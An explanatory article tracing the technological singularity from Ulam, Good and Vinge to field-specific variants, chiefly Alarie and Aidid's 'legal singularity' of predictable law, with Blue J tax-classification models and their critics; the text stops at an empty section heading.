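# Legal, economic, scientific and military variants of the technological singularity

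## The technological singularity and how other fields borrowed it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes too fast or too deeply for people to predict or control. In most versions, machine intelligence causes it, because once machines can design better machines, progress no longer depends on how fast people think. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, and a 2005 bestseller brought it to general readers.

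Since about 2015, writers in several other fields have borrowed the word "singularity" for thresholds in their own fields. In law, it means a state in which almost nobody needs to be unsure what the law requires. Economists have used it for growth that accelerates without limit, and writers on employment have used it for an economy that needs few human workers. In science, it means research that can proceed without waiting for human researchers, and in military writing, it means combat too fast for human commanders to direct. These variants, each confined to one field, share a name and sometimes little else, so it helps to start with what the original idea claims.

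### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). In one sentence, Ulam, a friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology was advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam did not make clear which of them chose the word, named no cause beyond technology in general, and gave no date. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, so that it has no limit there.

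Intelligent machines entered the history of the singularity with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good began from the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", and he guessed that the first one would incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) later quoted the paper's best-known passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far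 behind and make the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. The missed date doesn't undermine his argument that such a machine could design better machines, but the vagueness of "better" does weaken it. A machine might improve on its designers' work, but the improvement could be small or slow, and the next one could be harder to find. If the difficulty of each round grows faster than the machines' ability, the process slows down.

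Vinge combined Ulam's term "singularity" with Good's mechanism in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine effectively form one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The new intelligences would speed up progress and create still more intelligent successors on a shorter time scale. Vinge called this a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, people would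 get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

He also described a specific way the forecast could fail. Engineers might be unable to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful machines but no runaway improvement, and people would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress.

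Vinge anticipated two later variants in passing. He listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the symptoms of the singularity, and expected "true" technological unemployment to finally arrive. He also argued that no government could stop the process by law, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Vinge treated job losses as a symptom of the singularity and military rivalry as a driver of it, while later writers described each as a separate singularity.

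The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its largest audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition of the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge had written of a point rather than a period. Kurzweil arrived at a date of 2045 by extending long-run trends, including the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, objected in 2007 that this method fits badly with the older accounts. If self-improving machines cause a sudden upswing, as Good thought, or make the future unforeseeable, as Vinge thought, then past trends cannot predict what follows.

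### Three claims under one name

In 2009 the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his collaborators tried to assess the case against the singularity, but could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking. Accounts differed on whether the singularity was an event or a period, and on whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nevertheless concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century combine three claims.

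Acceleration is the claim that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. The quantity is intelligence for Good, computing per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic growth rates for the economist Robin Hanson. The physicist Eric Chaisson used energy rate density, roughly the energy that flows through a system each second for each gram of its mass.

Discontinuity is the claim that history has a turning point beyond which earlier experience is no guide. Eden traces this part of the singularity idea to black holes more than to mathematics. Just as nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens beyond its event horizon, nobody before the singularity can foresee what comes after it. Accounts of how long the turning point lasts range from a "hard takeoff" of hours to a wave of change spread over decades.

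Superintelligence is the claim that minds will appear whose abilities so far exceed human ones that measures such as IQ tests become meaningless. Eden distinguishes a scenario in which these minds are artificial from one in which technology amplifies human minds. Writers usually present the first as a threat and the second as salvation, and Eden blames much of the public confusion on people who mix them up.

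Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he rejects discontinuity because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the arrival of superintelligence above that of earlier complex systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar position in July 2026, when he announced that the singularity was under way and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

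An earlier definition, given by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues in *Singularity Hypotheses*, described an event or phase that will radically change human civilization before the middle of the century. They left superintelligence unstated because they took it as implied. The philosophical critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* builds on their work and restates the hypothesis as a quantity, its accelerated growth, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. This version does not specify the quantity, so a writer can choose intelligence, economic output or the tempo of battle, and superintelligence is no longer part of the hypothesis unless the writer adds it.

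Each variant borrows different parts of the original idea. Economists who ask whether growth will run away need the idea of acceleration, but not machines smarter than people. The military variant involves a discontinuity in who commands, and for that the machines need only be faster than officers. The legal variant describes an eventual legal order without uncertainty, which is closer to discontinuity than to endless growth.

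Some writers on the original idea regard this as a misuse. Transpolitica holds that the full force of the concept lies in a simultaneous disruption of all aspects of human life, and that changes in particular areas fall well short of it. That is a fair complaint about the word, but it does not refute the claims that lawyers, economists or soldiers make with it, which depend on evidence from their own fields. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces the subject to newcomers, people have also used the original term inconsistently, and researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims no longer use it much.

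### Exponential growth and finite-time growth

Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", and the phrase hides a distinction that matters for the economic variant above all. Let x be the quantity that grows, t the time in years, x0 the starting value, and k a constant. Two equations look much alike:

- dx/dt = kx. The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), which is exponential growth. It is finite at every date, however distant.
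- dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t), which reaches infinity at t = 1/(k·x0). Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

The two equations differ in their growth rate, which is the yearly increase as a share of x. The rate is constant at k in the exponential equation, but in the squared equation it is k times x, so it rises as x rises. If x0 = 1 and k = 0.03, both quantities start out growing at 3 per cent a year.

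| Years elapsed | Exponential growth (dx/dt = 0.03x) | Finite-time growth (dx/dt = 0.03x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 33⅓ | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential quantity doubles about every 23 years. The hyperbolic one takes 16.7 years to double, then 8.3 years to double again, then 4.2, and so on, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These infinitely many doublings take only 33⅓ years in total, so the quantity grows to infinity in that time.

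No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding by the date the formula gives. Before then, energy or materials will run short, or the relation the equation describes will change. Early data do little to distinguish the curves, which differ by about 6 per cent after ten years, less than the error in many economic series.

With dx/dt = kx^p, any exponent p above 1, not only 2, leads to a finite-time singularity, though it may be far off. At p = 1.1 and the same starting values, it takes 333 years. At p = 1 growth is exponential, and when p is between 0 and 1 the quantity keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If x is the skill of machines at designing machines, more skilled machines make faster progress whenever p is above 0. Good's argument that better machines design better machines is therefore compatible with an explosion, steady exponential growth, or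 a long slowdown. The outcome depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which has to be measured.

A quantity may also approach a ceiling or a floor. Many technologies have followed an S-curve, with growth that looks exponential at first and then flattens. Legal uncertainty cannot fall below zero. A variant of the singularity based on such a quantity may describe a great change, but not one that accelerates indefinitely.

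### A catalogue of thresholds

In 2023 Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, reviewed 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. He sorted the terms by whether they focus on the form of the AI system, the path by which developers might build it, its overall effect on society, or a critical capability that would mark a turning point. He grouped the critical capabilities into eight domains: moral or philosophical, economic, legal, scientific, strategic or military, political, exponential, and hazardous. The economic, legal, scientific and military domains match the fields that have their own version of the singularity.

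| Domain | Terms in Maas's review | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | High-level machine intelligence | On one definition, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| | Tech company singularity | A company becomes able to lead almost any industry after about a year of trying |
| | Artificial capable intelligence | AI that achieves complex goals with minimal oversight |
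| Legal | Advanced artificial judicial intelligence | AI that matches or surpasses people in everything relevant to judging |
| | Technological-legal lock-in | Courts that mix human and AI judgment let the law stagnate and lose legitimacy |
| | Legal singularity | Data and better inference make legal uncertainty obsolete |
| Scientific | Process-automating science and technology | AI that automates essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology |
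| | Scientist model | A single AI model with flexible, general research skills |
| Strategic or military | Decisive strategic advantage | Superiority sufficient for complete world domination |
| | Singleton | A world order with one decision-making agency at the top |

Only two of the ten terms contain the word "singularity". Neither "economic singularity" nor "battlefield singularity" is on the list, and Maas lists Good's intelligence explosion separately, under exponential capabilities. His review is therefore good evidence that people in these fields have come to think of AI in terms of thresholds, but weaker evidence that people in all of the fields think of those thresholds as singularities. The military terms on the list concern who ends up in control of the world, whereas the battlefield singularity concerns the speed of fighting.

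The variants that use the word "singularity" are recent. The economist William Nordhaus used it in the title of a paper on economic growth, and Calum Chace, a writer on AI, in that of a book about work. The legal scholar Benjamin Alarie applied it to law, and the statistician David Donoho to research that relies on shared data and code. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, took it from Chinese officers and strategists who were already writing about a singularity on the battlefield.

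| Variant | Work that established the term | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Economic singularity (growth) | Nordhaus, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* | 2015 |
| Legal singularity | Alarie, *The Path of the Law* | 2016 |
| Economic singularity (employment) | Chace, *The Economic Singularity* | 2016 |
| Battlefield singularity | Kania, *Battlefield Singularity* | 2017 |
| Singularity in science | Donoho, *Data Science at the Singularity* | 2023 |

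These works popularized each variant, but someone may well have used one of the phrases earlier. Hanson, for example, was writing about the singularity as an economist by 2008.

### Five questions for every variant

The variants keep different parts of the original idea, so a finding that supports one may be irrelevant to another. Asking the same five questions about each variant makes them comparable.

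- What quantity changes? For Good it was the intelligence of machines. An author who cannot name a quantity has no rate of change to argue about.
- What drives the change? Good's driver was a loop in which machines design machines. A variant may rely on a loop of its own, or on a steady outside cause such as cheaper computing, which can push a quantity a long way without ever feeding on itself.
- Does the quantity run away or settle? It may grow exponentially, head for a finite-time singularity, or level off.
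- What marks the threshold? Good's marker was the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task, which is at least something an observer could check. Numerical markers are easier to apply and age badly. In the 1990s the United States set export controls on "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.
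- When do its proponents expect it? Good's date has passed, Vinge's window closes in 2030, and Kurzweil's date is 2045. A variant with no date at all is harder to refute, which does not count in its favour.

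## How prediction is supposed to complete the law

Benjamin Alarie and Abdi Aidid, law professors at the University of Toronto, developed the idea of a legal singularity, a state with almost no legal uncertainty. Alarie coined the term in a 2016 article, and the two wrote the book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) together. They expect machines to complete the law by learning to predict it.

The idea that prediction could complete the law rests on the view that the law on a question is whatever a court would decide, so anyone who can predict the court knows the law. *The Path of the Law* (Alarie, 2016) takes its title from an 1897 essay by the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who thought that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". Holmes also wrote that by law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". *How Artificial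 Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* (Aidid and Alarie) presents this line as expressing a long-held aspiration to predict.

Alarie wrote that the legal singularity will arrive when two trends, the growing supply of data and improving methods for analysing it, "make legal uncertainty obsolete" (quoted in Eliot, 2020, *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*). People would still argue over what happened, but once a court had found the facts, the legal consequences would be clear. The book calls this condition functional completeness. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) describes it as a legal order in which practically any legal question has an instantaneous and just resolution. It requires complete law and a public that can easily find out its rights and duties, which the book calls "universal legal literacy". Critics, including Markou, dispute whether law can reach this condition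 and whether the result would still be law. The book devotes a chapter to answering the earlier critics.

### Rules, standards and incomplete law

Legislators can write a law as a rule or as a standard. A rule is precise and fixed in advance, like a speed limit. A standard is vaguer, and somebody has to supply its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver merged "reasonably safely". Both examples come from Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 4)*, a summary of the book's chapter on complete law. Even a rule can need interpretation. In Current Affairs' *How To Live Without Rules* (2018), a business that refuses to serve anyone without a shirt must decide whether a string vest counts as a shirt.

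Law uses both rules and standards because each has a weakness that the other lacks. People can know in advance what a rule requires, but the rule will cover some cases its drafters never meant to cover and miss others that they did. Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) note that applying the tax code word for word will sometimes tax the same income twice and let other taxpayers avoid tax through gaps in the code, so legislatures add broad anti-avoidance standards. A standard can fit every case, but people may learn what it required of them only after they have acted.

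The choice between a precise rule and a vague standard also depends on cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 million more to draft than a standard but saves $500 in legal advice and court time each time it applies. The rule pays for itself after 2,000 uses, so it is worth writing for common situations, while rare ones are better left to a standard. If AI cut the extra drafting cost to $100,000, the rule would pay for itself after 200 uses, and it would make sense to write rules for many situations that standards now cover. This is consistent with Alarie's first prediction for tax law, that it will rely less on standards that courts apply afterwards and more on complex systems of rules that taxpayers can query beforehand.

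The book gives the harm done by vague law as one reason to want this change. According to Blue J's summary, vague law gives people poor guidance on how to behave, makes errors more harmful, and damages relations between citizens and the bodies that judge them. The problem also gets worse over time, because people change their conduct to escape the laws that target them.

### From past cases to clearer law

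Researchers choose a legal question with two possible answers, read past court decisions on it, and record the facts of each case in a fixed form, along with the outcome. An algorithm then finds which combinations of facts go with which outcome. Given a new set of facts, it predicts the ruling and gives a confidence level as a percentage.

The book acknowledges that past decisions carry their prejudice into the model. Alarie and his co-authors cite a study that found the IRS, the US tax authority, was 2.9 to 4.4 times more likely to audit Black taxpayers than others. They warn that algorithms will perpetuate the disparity unless the IRS corrects for it.

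Next, the parties act on the prediction. In the standard economic account of litigation, two sides go to trial when they disagree so much about the likely outcome that no settlement suits both. Suppose a claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 80 per cent, a trial is worth $65,000 to the plaintiff. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 40 per cent, the defendant expects a trial to cost $55,000 and won't offer more than that, so they go to court. If both sides trust a model that gives the plaintiff a 60 per cent chance, a trial is worth $45,000 to the plaintiff and costs the defendant $75,000, so any settlement between those sums leaves both better off. The prediction can prevent a trial even if it leaves the outcome quite uncertain, as long as both sides believe it.

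A prediction can also change what people do before any dispute arises. A company can run a draft contract through the model, see which clause is likely to cause trouble, and rewrite it.

In the last step, lawmakers revise the law. Visible patterns in the rulings show where a law produces results that nobody wanted, and Blue J's *The Lawyers Catch 22* quotes Alarie's hope that people will use this knowledge to reform law that is "mis-specified". Alarie and colleagues add that software could forecast the effects of a draft law and propose new wording. More precise law is easier to predict, so the next round starts with less uncertainty.

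This last step depends on politics as much as on software. Even if a model can predict how judges apply a vague phrase, the phrase stays in the statute until a legislature replaces it. Judges cannot always make it more precise either. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen 2014) shows that in several areas of law the US Supreme Court has forbidden lower courts to develop subsidiary rules for applying its standards.

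### A radio host and an Uber driver

One question Alarie's models address is whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. Under US tax law, a company withholds payroll taxes from an employee's wages and pays a share itself, while a contractor pays a self-employment tax of 15.3 per cent. The IRS lists 20 factors that help to distinguish the two, covering who controls how the work is done, who bears its costs, and the parties' relationship. The weight of each factor varies with the circumstances. A lawyer cannot guess the outcome from the overall record, because past cases split almost evenly. Alarie and Gardhouse (2021) collected 361 federal tax cases from 1927 to 2021, and the courts found the workers to be employees in 183 of them and contractors in 178.

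Alarie ran the model on *Ramirez v. Commissioner*. Juan Ramirez was a presenter and manager at a Texas radio station in the Univision network. When the station got into financial difficulty in 2005, he found sponsors, agreed fees with them, and promoted their products on air and at public appearances. He declared the resulting $82,000 as freelance income, but the IRS argued that he had earned it as an employee. Univision owned the station and invoiced the sponsors, which supported the IRS, while Ramirez had made the deals on his own initiative and decided how to do the work, which supported him. The model predicted with 95 per cent confidence that a court would classify him as a contractor.

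The US Tax Court had already done so, so this was a demonstration rather than a forecast. The results are more useful where Alarie changed the facts. If Univision had decided when and where Ramirez met sponsors, and had required weekly reports, the model would still have predicted "contractor", but with only 66 per cent confidence. If Univision had also picked the sponsors, the prediction would have switched to "employee", at 68 per cent. The odds that Ramirez was a contractor went from 19 to 1 on the original facts to about 2 to 1, and then to about 1 to 2.

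Alarie and Gardhouse did the same for Uber drivers in California. In January 2020 Uber changed its contract to let drivers set their own fares, refuse rides without penalty and hire others to drive for them. It also spent millions on the campaign for Proposition 22, a state measure that lets app-based companies treat drivers as contractors under employment law if the companies guarantee minimum earnings and contribute to drivers' expenses and health care.

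| Terms for a part-time driver | Predicted status for federal tax |
|---|---|
| Contract from before January 2020 | Contractor (60% confidence) |
| All the freedoms of the January 2020 contract | Contractor (83%) |
| The same freedoms, with minimum pay and expenses | Contractor (67%) |
| The same freedoms, with minimum pay, expenses and health benefits | Employee (65%) |

According to these predictions, Uber's victory in state employment law weakened its position in federal tax law. Alarie and Gardhouse conclude that there is no single answer for Uber drivers as a group, because details such as part-time work can reverse the result.

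People can use the model to learn how uncertain their legal position is, but the position remains uncertain. If a lawyer learns that a case has a 67 per cent chance of winning, and the estimate is right, one client in three with such a case will still lose. Companies may even make the law harder to apply when they rewrite contracts to suit the model. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes a 2022 study of US tax returns in which Eleanor Wilking found that firms appear to exploit the distinction between employees and contractors. The book blames this kind of evasion for making law less certain over time, and a good prediction tool would make such evasion easier.

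### Microdirectives

A legislature that wanted precision everywhere would need more rules than anybody could write or read. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) proposed leaving both the writing and the reading to machines. Lawmakers would set a goal, software would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands for all possible scenarios, and a person facing a choice would receive the command that applied, called a micro-directive. A driver, for example, might see on the dashboard the speed allowed for this car, on this stretch of road, in this rain. A micro-directive works like a rule for the driver, because it is precise and comes in advance, but like a standard for the lawmaker, because it fits the circumstances.

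Aidid and Alarie adopt the idea and add a simpler device, the dynamic rule, which adjusts itself to keep a policy on target. Alarie and colleagues imagine a government that offers tax credits to halve greenhouse gas emissions in ten years. A dynamic rule would recalculate each year how much companies must cut to qualify. At a steady pace, the required cut is about 6.7 per cent a year. If emissions had fallen by only 10 per cent after five years, the rule would have to raise the requirement to about 11 per cent a year for the remaining five. A microdirective could also set different requirements for different companies, with tougher ones for the largest.

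Both devices need somebody to state the goal in terms that a machine can pursue, which is easier when the goal is measured in tonnes of carbon than when it is fairness between divorcing spouses. Microdirectives also need much more information about the people they apply to. Alarie accepted in 2016 that the finished legal system would be "beyond the complete understanding of any person", although everybody could know what it required of them at a given moment.

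### The tax models offered as proof

The book's case study in feasibility is another tax question, the economic substance doctrine, which Aidid and Alarie had already covered in the article *Predicting Economic Substance Cases with Machine Learning* (2020). US courts use the doctrine against arrangements that comply with the tax code but serve no real purpose apart from their tax effects. According to Blue J's *Economic Substance*, the tax code now contains a two-part test. The arrangement must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax. Either part can involve many factors, so the doctrine is difficult to model.

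The model uses past court decisions to predict whether a court would find that an arrangement has economic substance. According to Markou, the models are more than 90 per cent accurate at predicting judicial outcomes from past data. Blue J reports that its model matched the result in a case where the court used an older common-law test instead of the statutory one. If that holds generally, the facts of a case predict the outcome whichever test the judges say they are applying.

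How impressive 90 per cent is depends on which cases the score covers. A model can reproduce the decisions it learned from and still fail on new ones, so a fair test scores it only on cases held back from training. Blue J's figures for two related models do not clearly meet that standard. Alarie and Gardhouse report that their worker-classification model agreed with the courts in 97 per cent of cases, but they measured this over the whole database of decisions they had used to build it. Mondaq's *Blue J Predicts the Debt-Equity Distinction and Tribune Media* gives 95.6 per cent for a model that tells debt from equity, which the company back-tested on historical cases. An academic project on worker classification, *Determining Worker Type from Legal Text Data Using Machine Learning*, reports 91.5 per cent for a neural network.

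Since random guessing would get about half of the worker cases right, the models have probably found real patterns. They also have an advantage over a lawyer advising a client, because their facts come from judgments, where a court has already decided whom to believe and which facts are worth mentioning.

A forecast published before the ruling avoids these problems. Alarie and Yan (2021) used machine-learning models to assess the IRS's economic substance arguments in its then-pending dispute with the drug maker Perrigo. A federal court in Michigan rejected those arguments on 25 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perrigo Ruling a Blow to IRS Use of Economic Substance in Audits* (2025). A single case can show little about a model's accuracy, because a coin toss would have an even chance of predicting the ruling correctly. A convincing test would need a long series of published forecasts.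 For example, about 70 of every 100 forecasts that the model made with 70 per cent confidence should come true.

Alarie has a financial interest in the answer. He co-founded Blue J in 2015 to commercialize his research on legal prediction and is its chief executive. According to Alarie's website, Blue J has more than 5,000 organizations as customers, and Chace names Canada's Department of Justice and revenue agency among the users in *Ben Alarie*. Most of the accuracy figures come from the company or its staff, so independent tests would be more useful than further figures from them.

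### A slow approach to a stable state

Alarie told Canadian Lawyer, for its article *The Legal Singularity*, that the book's title plays on the runaway process in which machines invent better versions of themselves. In the process he describes, legal uncertainty shrinks instead. In 2016 he forecast three gradual transitions in tax law over the "coming decades". First, disputes would become easier to resolve as rules replaced standards. Then tax law would grow more complete and massively more complex. Finally, it would be completely specified, together with all other areas of law. The law would then stay "(more or less) in positive and normative equilibrium", which roughly means that people would agree on what the law is and have little reason to want it changed.

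The simplest formula for such a process is du/dt = −ku, where u is the share of legal questions without a clear answer and k is a constant. If u starts at 40 per cent and halves every ten years, it falls by 20 percentage points in the first decade, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. The decline slows as u approaches zero, which it never reaches. These numbers are illustrative, because legal uncertainty has no agreed unit. Clearer law makes prediction easier, which creates a feedback loop, but progress comes mainly from data and computing, which improve for reasons outside the law. The process does not require machines smarter than people.

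Alarie's own wording leaves room for doubt that law can become fully determinate. He wrote of "the elimination of legal uncertainty", yet he expected disputes about the legal meaning of agreed facts to become rare rather than end. In the book, "complete" law covers situations adequately but is not finished, and people would still campaign for changes and argue about what is just. Judges would compare the algorithm's answer with their own reasoning and look into any difference. These concessions make the claim more believable, but they also make it harder to tell when the threshold has been reached, because reasonable lawyers could disagree for decades about whether coverage is adequate. Alarie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "we are not yet on the cusp" of a legal singularity.

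### Levels of autonomy for legal AI

Eliot, an AI scientist and a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, sorted legal AI into seven levels of autonomy, based partly on those used for self-driving cars. He also marked where on this scale a legal singularity could begin.

| Level | What the software does | Legal singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; lawyers work by hand and on paper | None |
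| 1 | Simple assistance, such as word processing and online documents | None |
| 2 | Advanced assistance, such as plain-language queries and case prediction | None |
| 3 | Semi-autonomous legal reasoning, mostly in prototypes | Trial stage |
| 4 | Works autonomously within a limited area of law | In single fields, such as family law |
| 5 | Works autonomously in all areas of law | Across all law |
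| 6 | Exceeds human legal reasoning | Across all law, with abilities that nobody can yet describe |

The kind of case prediction that Blue J built its business on belongs to Level 2 of Eliot's scale. Level 4 is the lowest level at which he would expect a legal singularity in any field. In 2020 he placed most legal computing at Level 1.

Eliot's levels, however, rank how autonomous the machine is, while Alarie's definition concerns how certain the law is, and autonomy and certainty can exist without each other. A government could make tax law far more predictable without any AI by abolishing every deduction, and an autonomous AI judge could apply a vague standard in ways that nobody foresaw. Eliot points out that if the legal singularity simply means certainty, something other than machine learning might bring it about.

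### Language models and *Superjustice*

Each tax model answers one question, and people must first collect and code the cases. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can read judgments directly and answer questions that nobody coded in advance. Alarie and colleagues called generative AI "a critical enabler" of the legal singularity in 2023, when Blue J released a research assistant built on it. Such systems ease the shortage of data, but they usually answer in prose, without the tested percentage that a prediction needs to be meaningful.

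Early tools also made elementary legal mistakes. Simple Justice's *All Rise For Judge AI* (2024) complained of one that invented material, confused state with federal law, and failed to tell majority opinions from dissents. The last error can reverse an answer, since a dissent argues for a view the court rejected. Language models have improved much since then. Torres (2026), in *Data-Driven Decisions in the Courtroom (with Benjamin Alarie)*, reports that lawyers use AI to draft filings and manage their work, and that some firms build their own systems, although the legal world as a whole is still slow to adopt it. This is mostly Level 2 assistance on Eliot's scale. It is weak evidence for the legal singularity, because drafting a filing is a different task from predicting how a judge will rule on it.

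Alarie's latest book, *Superjustice* (Oxford University Press, 2026), written with Samuel Becher of Victoria University of Wellington, turns from the content of the law to its institutions. It starts from courts with long backlogs, legal services that people cannot afford, and laws too rigid for modern life. According to Alarie's website, the earlier book argued that law is becoming computable, and the new one is about what justice becomes when it is. *Superjustice* first argues that many legal institutions exist because legal help is scarce, slow and inconsistent. If computation removes those conditions, the institutions lose their purpose and something else has to replace them.

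University of Toronto's *Superjustice* describes a "dynamic, responsive framework" to replace a centralized system that treats everyone alike. This shifts the emphasis away from the original idea of settled law. A legal system that keeps adjusting to people's circumstances could give each person a clear answer at every moment and still never reach the equilibrium that Alarie described in 2016.

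## Whether fully predictable law is possible, and whether it would be law

Some critics of the legal singularity doubt that prediction can ever complete the law, either because of how judges reason or because there will not be enough data. Others accept that it could but object that the result would lack what makes law legitimate, or would no longer be law. Aidid and Alarie answer their critics in the fifth chapter of their book. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)* summarizes the replies briefly and favourably. Markou discusses them at length, but he is not neutral, because he and his co-author Simon Deakin, a Cambridge law professor, are among the critics the chapter answers.

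### Whether legal reasoning fits into data

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, expects most attempts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, as attempts to replace every standard with a rule have failed. Code removes the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language relies on. According to Markou, the chapter makes Pasquale the leader of those who think computation misses the subtext of legal reasoning and the social setting in which judges reason.

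The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's research project, COHUBICOL, treats law as we know it as a product of language, text and the printing press, so a move to code and data may change what law is. People can read a written rule in different ways and contest a reading they dislike, and then somebody has to decide. Hildebrandt thinks that legal certainty grows out of this process. For example, a tax statute written before smartphones may use the word "employee" without fixing its meaning for every future kind of job. A delivery rider can then argue that the word covers her, and a court must answer. Software that decides her status needs a definition before she makes her case. Software that explains itself might not help, according to Esposito (2021), because an explanation can be so precise that it leaves lawyers less freedom to interpret and contest the decision.

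Aidid and Alarie reply that these critics defend complexity for its own sake, and that Pasquale casts lawyers and judges as an elite who decipher the law, with everybody else in a minor role. They read studies of worker-classification cases in US federal courts as evidence that traditional legal reasoning by human judges produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. They also argue that computational law and traditional reasoning are both built from established rules and established facts.

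The point about human judges is fair, because the alternative to a model is a court with its own prejudices. But it also creates a difficulty for the legal singularity, because the models learn from those courts' rulings. The building-blocks reply covers only part of the law. *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity* (Deakin and Markou, 2020) quotes two researchers on AI and law, Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, who observed that judges must find acceptable solutions in exactly those cases where the facts, the rules, or the fit between them are controversial. In such cases, the software has no established elements to combine until the judge has decided.

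The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would answer the critics by judging the machine on its output. He argues that if a system reliably writes opinions that lawyers consider sound, they should accept it regardless of how it produces them. By that test, it doesn't matter that machines don't reason as judges do, but the test works only if lawyers can still recognize a sound opinion. Hildebrandt worries that they won't be able to, because people who leave the work to machines lose the skill to check it. Still, Jotwell quotes her view that machine learning may contribute to better-informed legal reasoning "if done well".

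### New facts and overruled precedents

In *Evolutionary Interpretation*, Deakin and Markou (2022) object that prediction covers only part of what courts do. Appeal courts correct lower courts, and a long run of cases can gradually correct a bad rule, much as training adjusts a neural network after each mistake. Machine learning can plausibly model that process. But courts also extend old concepts to unforeseen facts, and sometimes break with a precedent while applying it. Deakin and Markou attribute this to the flexibility of natural language, which allows existing precedents to be extended to new situations, and they doubt that machine learning can capture it well. They think machine learning may still help scholars understand how law changes over the long run.

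Reuben Binns, an Oxford computer scientist whom Markou quotes, notes that when a higher court overrules a decision, the old decision stops counting in every similar case. In machine learning, he says, new data "adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". The worker-classification model was trained on 361 decisions. If the US Supreme Court changed the test, its ruling would be just one of 362 cases in the data, though any competent lawyer would start from it.

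Engineers can get around this problem by deleting the overruled cases, giving the new ruling more weight, or handing its text to a language model with an instruction to follow it. But somebody must first decide how broadly the new ruling applies, and lawyers can argue about that for years.

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (2023) raises a related objection to automating judges. A model trained on judgments is a model of judges, and in common-law countries judges shape the law as well as apply it, because their rulings are a source of law. The paper concluded that language models came nowhere close to having the abilities this requires. Models have improved so much since 2023 that this conclusion now carries little weight. But the paper also argued that ethical concerns would remain even if models reached human level, and that argument still applies. A machine that extends the word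 "employee" to a new kind of work makes law for everyone who does that work, and skill alone does not give it the authority to do so.

The book's reply addresses almost none of this. According to Markou, a footnote cites his work with Deakin as support for Pasquale's view of judicial subtext. Markou and Deakin describe legal reasoning as experimentation, and Markou says the chapter takes this as indifference to the litigants on whom courts experiment. Aidid and Alarie could best answer by leaving overruling to human judges, who they expect will remain. But if a court can still overrule a precedent, nobody can be certain of its next decision, so the law would not be completely predictable.

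### Training data after the easy disputes settle

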